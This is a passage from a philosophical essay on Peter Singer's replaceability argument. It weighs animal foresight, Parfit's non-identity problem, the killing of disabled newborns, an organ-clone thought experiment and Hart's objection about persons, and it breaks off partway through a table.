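A better reply for Singer is that if dogs look forward to things, his argument does not cover the ones Disposapup kills. Answering Sztybel, he said emphatically that he was not claiming that dogs have no preferences about the future. Suppose Lockwood changed the example so that the company supplied goldfish and took them away before each holiday. Many people would find this wasteful or a little cold, but I doubt that many would find it as repellent. This could be because we believe less goes on in a goldfish's mind, which would support Singer. It could also be because families don't form friendships with goldfish, in which case our reaction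 to the puppies is partly about loyalty and tells us little about the value of a dog's remaining years.

### Leaving the newcomer out

The German philosopher Tatjana Višak thinks that utilitarians need not accept the argument. In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013) she defends the prior-existence view for all sentient beings, whether or not they are self-conscious. She argues that utilitarians ought to make existing animals as happy as possible but have no duty to create as many happy animals as possible. She also holds that coming into existence is no benefit to an animal, so the calf's life cannot make up for what the cow loses. On this view it is wrong to kill the cow even if she has no thoughts about the future. A goldfish has the same protection as a dog, though it may lose less by dying.

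That view also commits Višak to other claims, including that a couple who conceive a miserable child do not wrong it by doing so. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, finds her position very hard to defend for this reason. A life can surely be so bad that it would have been better never to exist, and if so, bringing someone into existence can harm them. Heikkinen also thinks Višak fails to reconcile her claim with cases in which a choice determines who will exist. Delon is more hopeful, noting that Višak draws on wider versions of the idea that an act must affect someone for better or worse, which may give her more ways to defend her view.

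The view also has an awkward consequence for a farmer who has no cow yet and will keep one only on the three-year plan. Before the first cow exists, neither her 3 units nor her lost 12 count, because her existence depends on the choice. Adopting the plan is therefore not wrong on account of any cow, but carrying it out is wrong from the third year on. A farmer who accepts the view can begin in good conscience but must then either break the plan or do wrong. A farmer who foresees this might reasonably wonder whether the permission to begin still has any force.

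The philosopher Abelard Podgorski uses a similar idea to defend people who eat meat, but not those who produce it. As Heikkinen explains it, Podgorski grants that animals have the same moral status as humans, that death harms them, and that creating a new animal does not make up for the harm. A farmer can choose to let a living cow live, so the cow has a complaint against a farmer who kills her. A shopper has no such choice, because the cow in the shop is already dead. Buying her meat only prompts somebody to breed another cow, whose life will be worth living overall. That cow cannot complain about the purchase, because she would never have existed without it. Podgorski compares the shopper to someone who learns from an oracle that buying a chocolate bar will lead, through a long chain of events, to the birth of a boy whose family will mistreat him and who will die young, but who will still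 be glad to have lived. He thinks it is permissible to buy the chocolate.

Heikkinen ultimately rejects the defence, and shows that even if it succeeds, it covers less than it seems to. A dairy cow first gives birth at about two years old and then gives milk until she is between four and six. Demand for milk can affect her while she is alive, because farmers meet it by making her pregnant again. So a person who buys milk may harm a cow that already exists, and on this reasoning milk is worse than beef. A neighbour who orders the pasture cow's meat before she is dead may also harm an existing cow, and could have asked the farmer to wait.

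### Which animals have a tomorrow

Unless the prior-existence view is right, a great deal depends on which animals are merely conscious. Singer has become more cautious about this. As Delon points out, in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* he gives most animals raised for food the benefit of the doubt, and even credits birds and fish with some capacity for looking ahead. He rejects the popular belief that fish have a three-second memory, though he says it is unclear whether any fish can consciously plan. Stephen Clark, another philosopher who responded to the chapter, complained that philosophers tend to repeat what the Stoics and Epicureans believed about animals. A woodlouse may only react to its immediate surroundings, speeding up where it is bright and dry until it ends up somewhere damp and dark, but Clark thought that few if any social animals lack all foresight.

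Some of the best-known evidence comes from western scrub-jays, American birds that hide food and come back for it. Singer discusses studies of them that appear to show anticipation. In one, *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues kept eight jays in cages with a compartment at each end. Each jay spent alternate mornings in the two compartments, one where it always got breakfast and one where it never did. After three mornings in each, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole pine nuts one evening, and places to hide them at both ends. The jays hid about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, they tended to hide each kind of food where they had learned it would be missing the next morning.

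This looks like planning for tomorrow's hunger, but it could also be a simpler habit of hiding food wherever food has been scarce. Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in a 2021 study of a related species, Eurasian jays. They set up the hiding places so that a jay planning ahead would distribute its food differently from a jay following the habit. In two experiments, the jays fit neither pattern and spread their food about evenly.

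Ravens have done well at a different task. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that five ravens that had learned to open a box with a stone tool would pick the tool from among other objects when the box was not there and save it until the box came back, even 17 hours later. Critics replied that the ravens had learned in training that the tool brings food, and might have picked it for that reason without thinking about the next day.

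Studies of farm animals deal with much shorter times. In a 2005 experiment by Siobhan Abeyesinghe and colleagues, hens could have three seconds at the feed after a two-second wait, or longer at the feed after a six-second wait. They showed self-control when the longer wait earned them 22 seconds of feeding, which shows some sensitivity to what will happen a few seconds later.

None of these experiments comes close to showing that an animal wants to go on living. A jay might store food for tomorrow's breakfast without thinking of itself as the one who will eat it. But Singer's line doesn't require a thought about death. He speaks of seeing oneself as existing over time and having interests that go beyond the moment, and a jay that really did plan its breakfast would have at least the second of these. The evidence described here doesn't settle whether cattle, the animals in the example, have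 either. Anyone who kills a cow on the ground that she has no interests beyond the moment is guessing, and a farmer can avoid acting on that guess by letting her live.

### Desires that take time

The philosopher Lori Gruen argues that Singer's question is too demanding. In her response to his chapter, she describes a cow that sets off for another part of the pasture where the grass is greener. If someone painlessly kills the cow on the way, her desire to get there goes unsatisfied. She must stay alive to satisfy it, so she has an interest in staying alive, even though she has no concept of life or death. Gruen thinks that any desire that stretches over time brings such an interest with it, as when chickens choose a spot and gather material for a nest, or a puppy wants someone to cuddle it. These animals can therefore lose something by dying even if they have no long-term plans.

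This seems right, but it may not show that killing the cow is a serious wrong. If death is bad for her because it stops her reaching the greener grass, then it is bad in the way that a closed gate is bad, and few people think that closing a gate on a cow is a serious wrong. An interest in living that derives from a desire can hardly be stronger than the desire itself. The farmer could also avoid frustrating the desire by killing her after she has eaten the grass, or while she is asleep. Gruen might answer that a sleeping cow still has desires, just as a sleeping person does, and that the cow will want grass again in the morning. But Singer doubts that a cow's desires last through the night, and Gruen herself allows that how long they last is an empirical question.

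Singer accepted much of what Gruen said. He explained that between the second and third editions he had come to think animals differ by degrees in their ability to anticipate the future, with no sharp cut-off. He now said that painlessly killing an animal with the kind of anticipation she describes is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

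The change matters for the pasture, though perhaps less than it sounds. Suppose that thwarting a three-year-old cow's small expectations subtracts 1 unit from the total, in addition to the loss of her remaining years. This assumes we can put thwarted desires and lost pleasure on one scale, which Singer admits is not easy. Five killings then subtract 5 units. In the first row of the table, the five cows' total falls from 15 to 10, and the farmer ought to keep the old cow. In the second row it falls from 30 to 25, which is still more than 18. So a small degree of foresight protects a cow from being replaced by one who would do equally well, but not by one who would do much better. Singer seems content with this. He says his claim that new preferences do not make up for thwarted ones is enough to defeat the argument for replacing one farm animal with another whose life is as good. He does not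 claim that it rules out killing one being to make way for a much better life.

### Varner's near-persons

Gary Varner, an American philosopher who developed Hare's utilitarianism, puts animals in three groups where Singer at first had two, as Delon explains in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*. Persons can tell the story of their own lives, which takes language, and Varner thinks we have no good evidence that any species but ours can do this. Near-persons cannot tell such a story but have a sense of themselves over time. He puts great apes, dolphins, elephants, scrub-jays and other members of the crow family in this group, and perhaps monkeys and rats. He calls other sentient animals merely sentient. This group covers most vertebrates, as well as octopuses and their relatives, and he puts most farm animals in it.

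Some of this disagreement with Singer is over words. A scrub-jay that sees itself as existing over time is a person on Singer's definition but only a near-person on Varner's. The larger difference is over replaceability. In the editions of *Practical Ethics*, Singer holds that being a person is what makes an individual irreplaceable. Varner thinks that near-persons have more at stake in their lives and can be harmed in more ways, because they can remember and make plans that matter to them. But Delon counts him among the writers who accept that both persons and other animals are replaceable in principle, and on that reading a richer life makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

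The middle group also makes little difference to farming. Delon notes that about 98 per cent of the animals that Americans deal with are farm animals, and that people kill around 70 billion land animals for food each year. Nearly all of these are merely sentient in Varner's scheme. If stronger evidence put hens or pigs in the middle group, Varner would have to change his verdict on farming.

Varner protects the rest mainly through intuitive rules of the kind Hare recommended. One would forbid killing sentient animals unnecessarily, and another would require respect for them. He condemns factory farming and industrial fishing, which fail to respect animals' most basic interests. But he does not think the rule against unnecessary killing forbids killing when the practice as a whole does the most good. He likes a proposal to run bison across unfenced ranges on the American Great Plains, on the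 scale of several states, and shoot selected animals where they graze, with as little pain and disturbance to the herd as possible.

Delon argues that people cannot both respect an animal and regard it as replaceable, as Varner asks them to. Following Bernard Williams, a critic of Hare, he says that a habit of respect works only if people see the animal as valuable in itself, and that it becomes unstable once they understand it as a device for producing the most welfare. Hare had compared himself to a commander who can think about tactics and the aim of the battle at the same time, and Varner cites psychological research that finds both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in the same people. Delon answers that this research doesn't support the idea that our intuitions are the ones careful utilitarian thinking would have chosen. He also cites a 2015 study by Hank Rothgerber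 in which people who ate only humanely produced meat were less likely than vegetarians to think they should stick strictly to their diet, broke it more often, and felt less guilty when they did.

Delon calls his own predictions about behaviour speculative, and the Rothgerber result is about how strictly people keep to a diet, which is different from how they regard a cow. If Delon's objection succeeds, Varner has chosen the wrong rules for ordinary people to live by, but it does not follow that the fifth cow fails to make up for the first. The objection does cast doubt on whether a farmer could care for a cow as a particular animal for three years and then stop on schedule, as the example requires.

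## A postponed pregnancy, a disabled newborn and a clone bred for organs

A newborn baby has no more idea of its own future than a hen, and quite possibly less. Singer draws his line without regard to species, so if hens are replaceable, some human beings should be too. McMahan notes that Singer had recognised this by 1985, and that people vilified him for his claim about fetuses and infants, not the earlier one about animals. Singer approaches that claim through a story about two women who do not kill anyone.

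### The pill and the three-month wait

Derek Parfit tells a story about two women. The first is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. She can cure it by taking a pill that has no side effects. The second has not conceived yet, but she has a temporary condition that will give the same defect, this time incurable, to any child she conceives in the next three months. If she waits, her child will not have it. The first woman doesn't bother to take the pill, and the second doesn't bother to wait.

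Singer thinks that if waiting is no harder than taking a pill, the two women have done something equally wrong. But only the pregnant woman has harmed her child, because her daughter would have had a better life if she had taken the pill. The other woman's daughter would never have existed if her mother had waited three months, since a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, in which an act seems wrong although it leaves nobody worse off. It also arises in Singer's climate example.

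In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Parfit gave an early version of the puzzle in which the woman could wait two months to conceive. He compared the disability to the loss of a leg that a surgeon amputates to save a patient's life. The surgeon does not harm the patient in any morally relevant sense. Similarly, this child could receive life only with the disability. Parfit also argued that the puzzle does not depend on a disputed theory of identity. Some philosophers believe that a person could have come from different cells, or even different parents, if the resulting child was similar enough. Even on that theory, the woman who waits has a different child, because children conceived two months apart are as unlike as ordinary siblings.

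Suppose the defect shortens a good life from 80 years to 60. On the total view, each woman's choice means 20 fewer years of good life. On the prior-existence view, only the pregnant woman's choice causes a loss, because the other woman's daughter loses nothing and the child she might have had instead doesn't count. Singer concludes that if the woman who would not wait did wrong, the prior-existence view has left something out. Her daughter's life is worth living, so the wrong must lie in not having the child she could have had instead. This gives weight to a being who would exist only if she chose to wait. Singer argues that anyone who accepts this has moved to the total view or something closer to it, and is a step nearer to accepting replaceability.

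The prior-existence view, read strictly, may excuse the pregnant woman too. She could end the pregnancy, so whether her child will exist depends on what she does. Parfit raised this difficulty with a different example, a woman who refuses treatment before conceiving and who could have stayed childless. He thought the remedy was to compare two options at a time. If we compare taking the pill with not taking it, the child exists either way, so its loss counts.

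Some people also doubt that the two women are equally at fault, and Singer offers his climate example partly for them. Someone could think that waiting is clearly better and still put a little less blame on the woman who doesn't wait, because nobody has a grievance against her.

### When the number of lives changes

McMahan accepts the judgment about the two women for the sake of argument but denies that it bears on replacement. Each woman will have one child whatever she decides. Parfit called decisions like these Same Number Choices, because the same number of people exist in every outcome. Replacement is a Different Number Choice, because if a farmer kills a cow and raises a calf in her place, two animals will have lived instead of one.

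McMahan uses two pairs of options to show that this matters. Parfit thought that the reason to have a child who will live to 80, instead of a different child who will live to 60, is just as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Both add 20 years of life, and some people will agree that they matter equally. Now suppose someone can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or cause a new person to exist who will live to 60. Both options add 60 years of life, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the 20-year-old. He points out that Parfit never said it was.

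Parfit tentatively proposed a principle, Q, that covers only the women's case. As Lawlor quotes it, Q applies only where the same number of people would ever live in either outcome, and it ranks the outcome whose people have the lower quality of life as worse. The table compares Q with the two views Singer considers.

| Choice | Total view | Prior-existence view | Principle Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pregnant woman refuses the pill | Worse by 20 years | Worse by 20 years | Worse |
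| The other woman does not wait | Worse by 20 years | No difference | Worse |
| Someone creates a person who will live to 60 and lets the 20-year-old die | No difference | Worse by 60 years | Does not apply |

So a person can blame the woman who would not wait and still deny that a new life makes up for a death. But Q seems to describe our judgments more than it explains them. Parfit had said in 1976 that a similar principle "seems a cheat", because it treats all the children a woman might have as if they were one child.

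The idea is also hard to extend to choices that change the number of people. In the 1970s, hoping to avoid the total view, Singer proposed that when two policies lead to populations of different sizes, we should compare the smaller population with an equal number of the best-off people in the larger one. Parfit showed that this proposal leads to circular rankings. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country can have 100 people at level 10, or 200 people with half at 11 and half at 5, or 400 people with 100 at 9, another 100 at 8 and the rest at 3. The population of 200 ranks above the population of 100, because its best-off hundred are at 11. The population of 400 ranks above the population of 200, because its best-off two hundred average 8.5 against 8. But the population of 100 ranks above the population of 400, by 10 to 9. This does not show that the total view is right, and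 Singer admits that philosophers have yet to find a view that most of them think even tolerable.

McMahan also finds that Parfit and Singer disagree about benefits to existing people. Parfit thought that the reason to benefit an existing person is no stronger than the reason to have a better-off child instead of a worse-off one. Singer thinks that satisfying what an existing person wants matters more than producing an equal amount of impersonal good, so he can use Parfit's judgment only when the one who would benefit has no wants yet, as with a fetus.

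Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, introduced the journal issue that carried McMahan's paper. He declined to answer its contributors in detail, saying that he now had better uses for his time, and invited younger philosophers to reply for him. One reply would start from Singer's view that a life gains its full moral significance only when someone is aware of existing over time. If we count only lives in that sense, parents who replace a newborn end up with one person, and so does the woman who postpones her pregnancy. But this count leaves out the baby who died, who could feel pleasure and pain. The reply also does not work for hens, because they do not become persons. McMahan's objection therefore seems to weaken the argument about farm animals more than the argument about infants.

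### A newborn with haemophilia

Singer distinguishes two kinds of illness in newborns. A child with Tay-Sachs disease becomes blind, deaf and paralysed, and usually dies before the age of five. Singer judges that such a life is not worth living, and both the total and the prior-existence views imply that, if the parents agree, it is better to help the child die. This conclusion does not depend on the parents having another child. *Infanticide in bioethics* (Baranová, 2025) describes the replaceability argument as applying to infants likely to suffer more than they enjoy, but the argument is unnecessary for those infants and matters only when the life lost would have been a good one.

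Singer's example is haemophilia, in which the blood does not clot properly and a slight injury can cause painful internal bleeding. A child with the condition will spend a lot of time in hospital and miss most sports, but most people with it find their lives definitely worth living. Suppose a woman who wants two children has a healthy child and then a boy with haemophilia. Caring for him would make a third child impossible, but if he died she would have another, who would probably be healthy. If the boy's future would contain 50 units of welfare and the next child's 60, killing him is a loss of 50 on the prior-existence view, and therefore wrong. On the total view it is a gain of 10, and Singer says it would be right if it had no bad effects on others.

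This reasoning also applies to healthy infants. Singer says that no infant, disabled or not, has as strong a claim to life as someone who sees themselves as existing over time. A healthy baby is usually protected because its parents want it or another couple would adopt it. On the total view alone, parents who could somehow be sure of a slightly happier child next time would have the same reason to replace a healthy one.

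Singer thinks people who are shocked by this already accept something like it. At one time doctors could discover the sex of a fetus but could not test it for haemophilia, which in practice affects only males. Women who carried the gene avoided having a child with the disease by aborting every male fetus, although half of these were healthy, and Singer says there was no great outcry. Baranová cites studies in which 67 to 85 per cent of women in the United States, and 92 per cent in England and Wales, ended the pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome. Singer observes that many then start another pregnancy, and argues that those who do so to have a child without the condition are treating fetuses as replaceable. If that is acceptable before birth, he finds it hard to see why it should not be acceptable just after, since newborns are no more self-aware than fetuses.

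The practice may not show what Singer thinks it does. A woman who believes that the death of a fetus is no loss does not need another child to make up for it, and the people who accept her abortion don't ask whether she will conceive again. Many of them think she may end any pregnancy because it is her body. Baranová reports a related objection by the philosopher Lindsay Porter to Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, who had defended infanticide as "after-birth abortion". Porter argued that the moral situation of a fetus differs from that of a newborn, so a justification for killing one need not apply to the other. Regina Rini added that one of Giubilini and Minerva's arguments could as easily support banning abortion. Someone who is certain that killing newborns is wrong, and who agrees with Singer that birth makes no difference, may also conclude from his argument that abortion should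 be banned.

### The conditions that Kuhse and Singer set

In April 1982 a boy with Down syndrome was born in Bloomington, Indiana, with a defect of the oesophagus that prevented normal feeding. His parents refused surgery, several courts declined to intervene, and he died six days later, as *Withholding Treatment from Baby Doe* recounts. The Reagan administration then intervened to protect infants like him. Helga Kuhse, an Australian philosopher, and Singer criticised the administration. A letter to The New York Review of Books argued in reply that withholding routine care from a child with an intellectual disability violates the child's civil rights, and that parents should not decide alone because they may want the child dead.

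Kuhse and Singer published *Should the Baby Live?* in 1985. According to Baranová, they held that killing a baby wrongs parents who want it, and that killing is unjustified if someone else is willing to adopt the child. They also held that infants have a right to be free from pain even if they have no right to life. Their safeguards drew on a bill that a British parents' group had proposed after prosecutors charged a doctor with murdering an infant with Down syndrome. The parents would have to consent in writing, and two doctors with at least seven years' experience, one of them a paediatrician, would have to certify the case.

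The book also sets a 28-day period. Baranová describes this as a time when the infant has full legal protection, but it makes more sense as the time in which the parents may decide. An extract from an earlier edition of *Practical Ethics*, posted in 2012 as *Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability*, suggests that disabled newborns might not have a right to life until "a week or a month after birth". In the third edition this became "some time after birth". Singer also dropped the extract's closing claim that killing a disabled infant is very often not wrong at all. He wrote instead that when the infant's life is worth living, whether killing is wrong depends on which version of utilitarianism one accepts.

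These rules do not fully meet the letter's objection, which concerned a conflict between parents and child. Doctors can confirm a diagnosis, but the parents' consent does not settle that conflict. Kuhse and Singer could answer that there is less of a conflict than it seems, because a newborn has an interest in not suffering but none in growing up, though that answer assumes the point in dispute.

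The rule about adoption follows from the condition that there is room for only one. If another couple will bring up the boy with haemophilia, his mother can have her next child anyway. The same is true if a health service pays for his treatment and for help at home. Whether he is replaceable can therefore depend on how much tax his neighbours are willing to pay, as the old hen's fate depended on how rich the farmer was.

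Dutch practice does not consider a possible next child. The Groningen Protocol, which doctors and prosecutors in the Netherlands drew up in 2004, allows doctors to end a newborn's life if the child's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, two independent physicians confirm the diagnosis, both parents consent, and the doctors report the case. Baranová notes that the protocol does not come from Singer's theory. Doctors reported 22 cases between 1997 and 2004, before the protocol came into use, and only three in the 18 years after it. As with Tay-Sachs disease, the reason for ending life in these cases is the child's own suffering.

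### What disabled people object to

Many disability advocates say that replacing a fetus or a newborn because of a disability sends disabled people the message that their lives are less worth living. Singer answers with thalidomide, a drug that caused many children to be born without arms or legs when their mothers took it during pregnancy. The manufacturer withdrew it and paid compensation. Singer argues that if we thought disability made no difference to how well a life is likely to go, we could have left the drug on sale for women who found it a useful sleeping pill. He says that believing it is better to have limbs shows no disrespect to people without them. He adds that he only wants to let parents decide, and that the interests of disabled people who are living their own lives count as much as anyone's.

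The thalidomide example shows that most people think it better to be born with limbs, but not that one child may be killed to make room for another, because thalidomide injured particular children who would otherwise have had arms and legs. Like the pregnant woman's daughter, they can complain that they would otherwise have been better off. A parent can be glad that the drug is gone and still think it monstrous to kill a child it injured.

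Baranová also reports objections from two disability scholars, Adrienne Asch and Eva Feder Kittay. They argue that Singer's judgments about quality of life reflect the prejudices of people without disabilities, and that discrimination and a lack of support harm disabled people more than their impairments do. Singer can accept that much of this is true of particular conditions, since his argument needs only a difference in expected welfare, whatever its cause. But if the difference comes mainly from how other people behave, killing the child seems a strange response.

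The difference is also hard to predict. Singer says that parents who decide after birth can know far more about the child's condition than prenatal tests can tell them. Yet Baranová cites research in which 28 to 36 per cent of surviving American infants born at 22 to 24 weeks had a moderate to severe impairment by about age two, and doctors often cannot tell early on which infants these will be. The calculation also requires predicting how life would go for a second child who has not been conceived.

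In *How Should We Think About the Interests of the Child?*, Glover describes how doctors in intensive care should reason and, he believes, normally do. They ask whether this baby has a decent chance of a good life and is likely to be glad that they kept it alive. They do not withdraw life support just because the baby will probably fall below a statistical norm. By this reasoning, the boy with haemophilia should live, whatever his mother's plans.

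Opposition to Singer was fiercest in German-speaking countries. In *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, Pauer-Studer thought some forms of this opposition were clearly unacceptable but the reaction was at least understandable. The suspicion that his views lead towards eugenics has persisted. Like Singer's own warning about where eating meat leads, this suspicion is a prediction about what people would do if they adopted a practice.

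### A clone for every child

Singer's most extreme case challenges people who use the replaceability argument to defend eating meat. In it, parents can order a clone of each newborn child as a future organ donor. The clones grow in artificial wombs and live apart from other people, so that parents do not become attached to them. Technicians alter them as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. They live like happy, well-kept babies until someone kills them humanely and transplants their organs into the people they were copied from, most of whom are adults by then. The recipients' payments fund the rearing of the next clones. Buddhists object and recommend letting the clones live out their natural lifespan. A modern Leslie Stephen replies that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone, and that there would be no clones if everyone were Buddhist.

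The clones meet every condition that Stephen's pig was supposed to meet. If anything, the case for killing them is stronger, because an organ can give its recipient years of life, a greater benefit than a meal of bacon. Singer thinks that only a speciesist, someone who favours human beings simply because of their species, could easily accept the argument for pigs and reject it for clones. Anyone who finds the clones horrifying should therefore reconsider whether the argument justifies killing the pig.

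One difference is that the technicians deliberately stunt the clones, which would otherwise have become ordinary people. That seems wrong in the same way as refusing the pill, and nobody does it to pigs. But many people would find the organ bank hardly less disturbing even if the embryos came from cells that could never have produced a more developed mind.

Philosophers who follow Kant offer another difference. Baranová explains that Christine Korsgaard bases human dignity on belonging to a rational kind rather than on being able to reason now, which would protect the clones but not pigs. Singer would ask why the abilities of other members of a group should decide how we treat an individual who lacks them. The legal philosopher Robert George answers more specifically that a newborn is the same continuing organism as the adult it will become. Singer objects that arguments from potential would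 equally count against contraception and celibacy, though George can reply that before conception there is no organism to have the potential. George's answer still applies much better to the newborn with haemophilia than to the clone, which will never become an adult who can reason.

A person could also accept the organ bank, because Singer's test shows only that the two cases should be judged the same way.

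### Weak interests instead of none

McMahan agrees with Singer that some animals and human beings are replaceable, but he thinks they still have some interest in living. On his account, the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be when it came and on how strong the psychological connections are between the being now and its later self. An adult has many such connections, including memories, beliefs, plans and traits of character. A conscious fetus has only one, the continuity of its consciousness, and a newborn has slightly more.

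He uses an example from Bernard Williams to show that this connection matters even on its own. Suppose you know that over the next hour someone will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and traits while your brain stays conscious, and will then torture your body. It still seems rational to be afraid. If so, being the same continuing mind gives you some reason to care about what happens later, even when nothing else connects you to that future.

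On a more traditional view, you have reason to care about a future experience simply because it will be yours, and an experience is either yours or not. The essay *The Time Relative Account of Interests* explains Parfit's case against that view. In his example, a surgeon transplants one half of a dying man's brain into each of his two brothers, whose own cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed. Two people wake up, each with a claim to be the man's continuation. He can't be identical with both, since they are two people, but it would be odd for him to think this outcome is as bad as ordinary death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the relations between earlier and later states of mind, which can be stronger or weaker.

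This makes sense of some common beliefs. Hardly anyone thinks that the death of a fetus is a worse misfortune than the death of a 20-year-old, though the fetus loses more years. *Creating Human Beings*, a chapter on bioethics, uses the same idea to argue that even a late abortion can be justified for a morally important reason. The account also helps explain why many people think it worse to injure a fetus than to kill it, a puzzle McMahan had discussed in *Paradoxes of Abortion and Prenatal Injury*. A fetus that survives with an injury becomes a person with strong interests, which the injury sets back for life, whereas a fetus that dies never has such interests. So the pregnant woman who refuses the pill can do a serious wrong even if ending the pregnancy would have been permissible.

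McMahan holds that killing a newborn frustrates a real interest, and that the reason not to do so is of the same kind as the reason not to kill an adult, though much weaker. He thinks the impersonal reason to create a better-off child can override it when only one of the two children can live, particularly if the newborn has a condition that would make its life unusually short or poor. He supports this by comparing a fetus late in the third trimester with a premature baby who is younger and less developed. He says that anyone who thinks there is a reason to replace the fetus ought to think the same about the baby. Porter's point also applies here, since the pregnant woman's claim over her own body no longer applies after birth, but it concerns who may decide, not how much the baby loses.

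McMahan gives no figures and does not say exactly how the two kinds of reason combine. But he says that the reason against killing a newborn is stronger than Singer believes, which suggests that the newborn's interest counts in addition to the welfare lost. The table uses assumed values of 60 units for a healthy life, an added 2 for a newborn's interest, and an added 1,000 for a 20-year-old's.

| Who dies and who replaces them | Welfare lost | Welfare created | Interest frustrated | Result |
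|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn with haemophilia, by one healthy child | −50 | +60 | −2 | +8 |
| Healthy newborn, by one healthy child | −60 | +60 | −2 | −2 |
| 20-year-old, by one healthy child | −45 | +60 | −1,000 | −985 |
| 20-year-old, by eighteen healthy children | −45 | +1,080 | −1,000 | +35 |

On this reading, a newborn has the same limited protection that Singer gives a cow with a little foresight. The replacement's life would have to be better than the victim's by a margin that grows as the victim's mind develops. Parents could not kill one healthy baby and replace it with another, which Singer's version allows if nobody else is affected.

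McMahan's account is less help with the clones. Their ties to their future selves are as weak as an infant's and stay that way, and since they never become persons, stunting them does not set back any strong interest that they later acquire. The people who receive their organs have strong interests in staying alive, and it seems these could outweigh the clones' interests even if no one bred a replacement. The same reasoning gives weaker support for killing a pig when the diner's only stake is a taste for bacon. So someone who accepts McMahan's account may find it easier to defend breeding clones for organs than raising pigs for meat, which is the reverse of how most people feel.

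The last row of the table is also a problem for McMahan. If only the sum counts, enough new lives will outweigh any person's interest in living, however strong, so he adds a separate constraint against killing persons. Singer hoped to protect persons without such a constraint, by arguing that satisfying a new being's desires adds nothing that could make up for thwarting a person's desire to live.

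## A person who wants to go on living

Ann is forty and paints for a living. She wants to go on living, finish the pictures she has planned and see her children grow up. Suppose someone could kill her painlessly in her sleep, and that a child, Bella, would then be born who could not otherwise exist. Bella's life would be as good as the rest of Ann's would have been, and nobody else would be better or worse off. Singer thinks the killing would be wrong because of what Ann wants for her future.

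1. Ann is self-conscious, so she can want things for her own future, including to be alive in it.
2. Killing her thwarts that want, and a preference utilitarian counts this as a loss even though Ann never feels it.
3. Bella will have wants too, but satisfying hers does not satisfy Ann's.
4. Creating a want and then satisfying it adds nothing to the sum in itself.
5. So Bella's satisfactions cannot make up for Ann's loss, and killing Ann is wrong unless the wants of people who exist anyway outweigh hers.

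This argument does not protect merely conscious animals, whichever animals those turn out to be, because they have no wants of the kind described in the first step. For Ann, the fourth step matters most. The third step is obviously true, but a utilitarian does not require compensation to go to the person who suffered the loss. If Bella's gains could cancel Ann's losses, it would not matter that Ann received none of them.

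The argument also depends on Ann's wanting to live. She still wants this while asleep, but some people lose the desire for a while, such as a man whose wife has just left him. R. G. Frey, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism who responded to Singer's chapter, asked which desires a preference utilitarian should count. Singer answered that he counts the desires we would have if we were fully informed and thinking calmly. The husband would presumably want to live if he could see how he will feel in two years, so on this account killing him is wrong. Singer admits that what is good for a person may then differ a lot from what he thinks is good, however hard others try to inform him. Someone who is informed and calm but doesn't care whether he lives would also be as replaceable as a cow, unless his death thwarted some other desire of his.

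### Hart's objection

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition of *Practical Ethics* in the New York Review of Books in May 1980, under the title *Death and Utility*. He argued that a preference utilitarian has to treat persons as replaceable, just as a hedonist does. Both want to maximise something, either happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. Preference utilitarians also accept that other people's preferences can outweigh a person's own, even the desire to live. In a passage Singer quotes, Hart asked why a person's preferences could not also be outweighed by new preferences "created to take their place".

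Singer cannot escape the objection by denying that other people's preferences can outweigh the desire to live. Frey imagined that millions of people intensely want you dead, and saw no reason why your one desire should count for more than all of theirs. Singer replied that all desires count at the most basic level, even those of a sadist or a rapist. He thinks that victims of torture suffer far more from it than sadists would from going without it, so people should make torture a crime and give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. This is a reason for a rule that protects people like Ann. But her desire to live is still only one of many desires to be weighed, and Hart asked why a desire should count for nothing just because it is new.

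By the time Bella is forty, she will have plans and a family of her own, and will want to live as much as Ann did. McMahan restates the challenge by supposing that the newcomer's desire to live will be at least as strong as the victim's and at least as likely to be satisfied. If we add up every preference that anyone ever satisfies, replacing Ann does not reduce the total. According to the notes to *Practical Ethics*, Singer replied to Hart in a letter published that August. He gave a fuller answer in the book's second edition.

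### Thirst and the moral ledger

According to Singer, a theory can require us to maximise the satisfaction of preferences without requiring us to create preferences in order to satisfy them. Similarly, a nurse who is supposed to relieve her patients' thirst does not do her job better by salting their food so that she can bring them more water.

Singer asks what we would choose for ourselves. Anyone with an unsatisfied want would rather have it satisfied, other things being equal, because that is what having a want is. Whether we would welcome a new want depends on what it is. People go for a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, and some take supposed aphrodisiacs when they expect a chance to have sex. They do so because the new want leads to more pleasure, which they already wanted. But we do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Singer concludes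 that creating a preference and satisfying it is in itself neither good nor bad.

Persson was not sure that Singer kept to this. In the second edition, Singer wrote that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable. Persson objected, in a note to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, that this sounds like classical utilitarianism and is hard to reconcile with the ledger that Singer then describes. In the third edition, Singer changed the wording to desirable in terms of our other longstanding preferences, which fits preference utilitarianism better. But the new wording gives no guidance about Bella, because before she exists she has no longstanding preferences by which to judge whether her new ones are worth having.

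On the debit view, creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in Singer's ledger, and satisfying the preference cancels it. Suppose Ann's wants for her future have a total strength of 100, and she would satisfy all of them if she lived. The middle column of the table counts each satisfied want as a gain and each thwarted want as zero, which is one way of doing the sum Hart had in mind. The last column follows the debit view.

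| What happens | Satisfied wants count as gains | Debit view |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lives | +100 | 0 |
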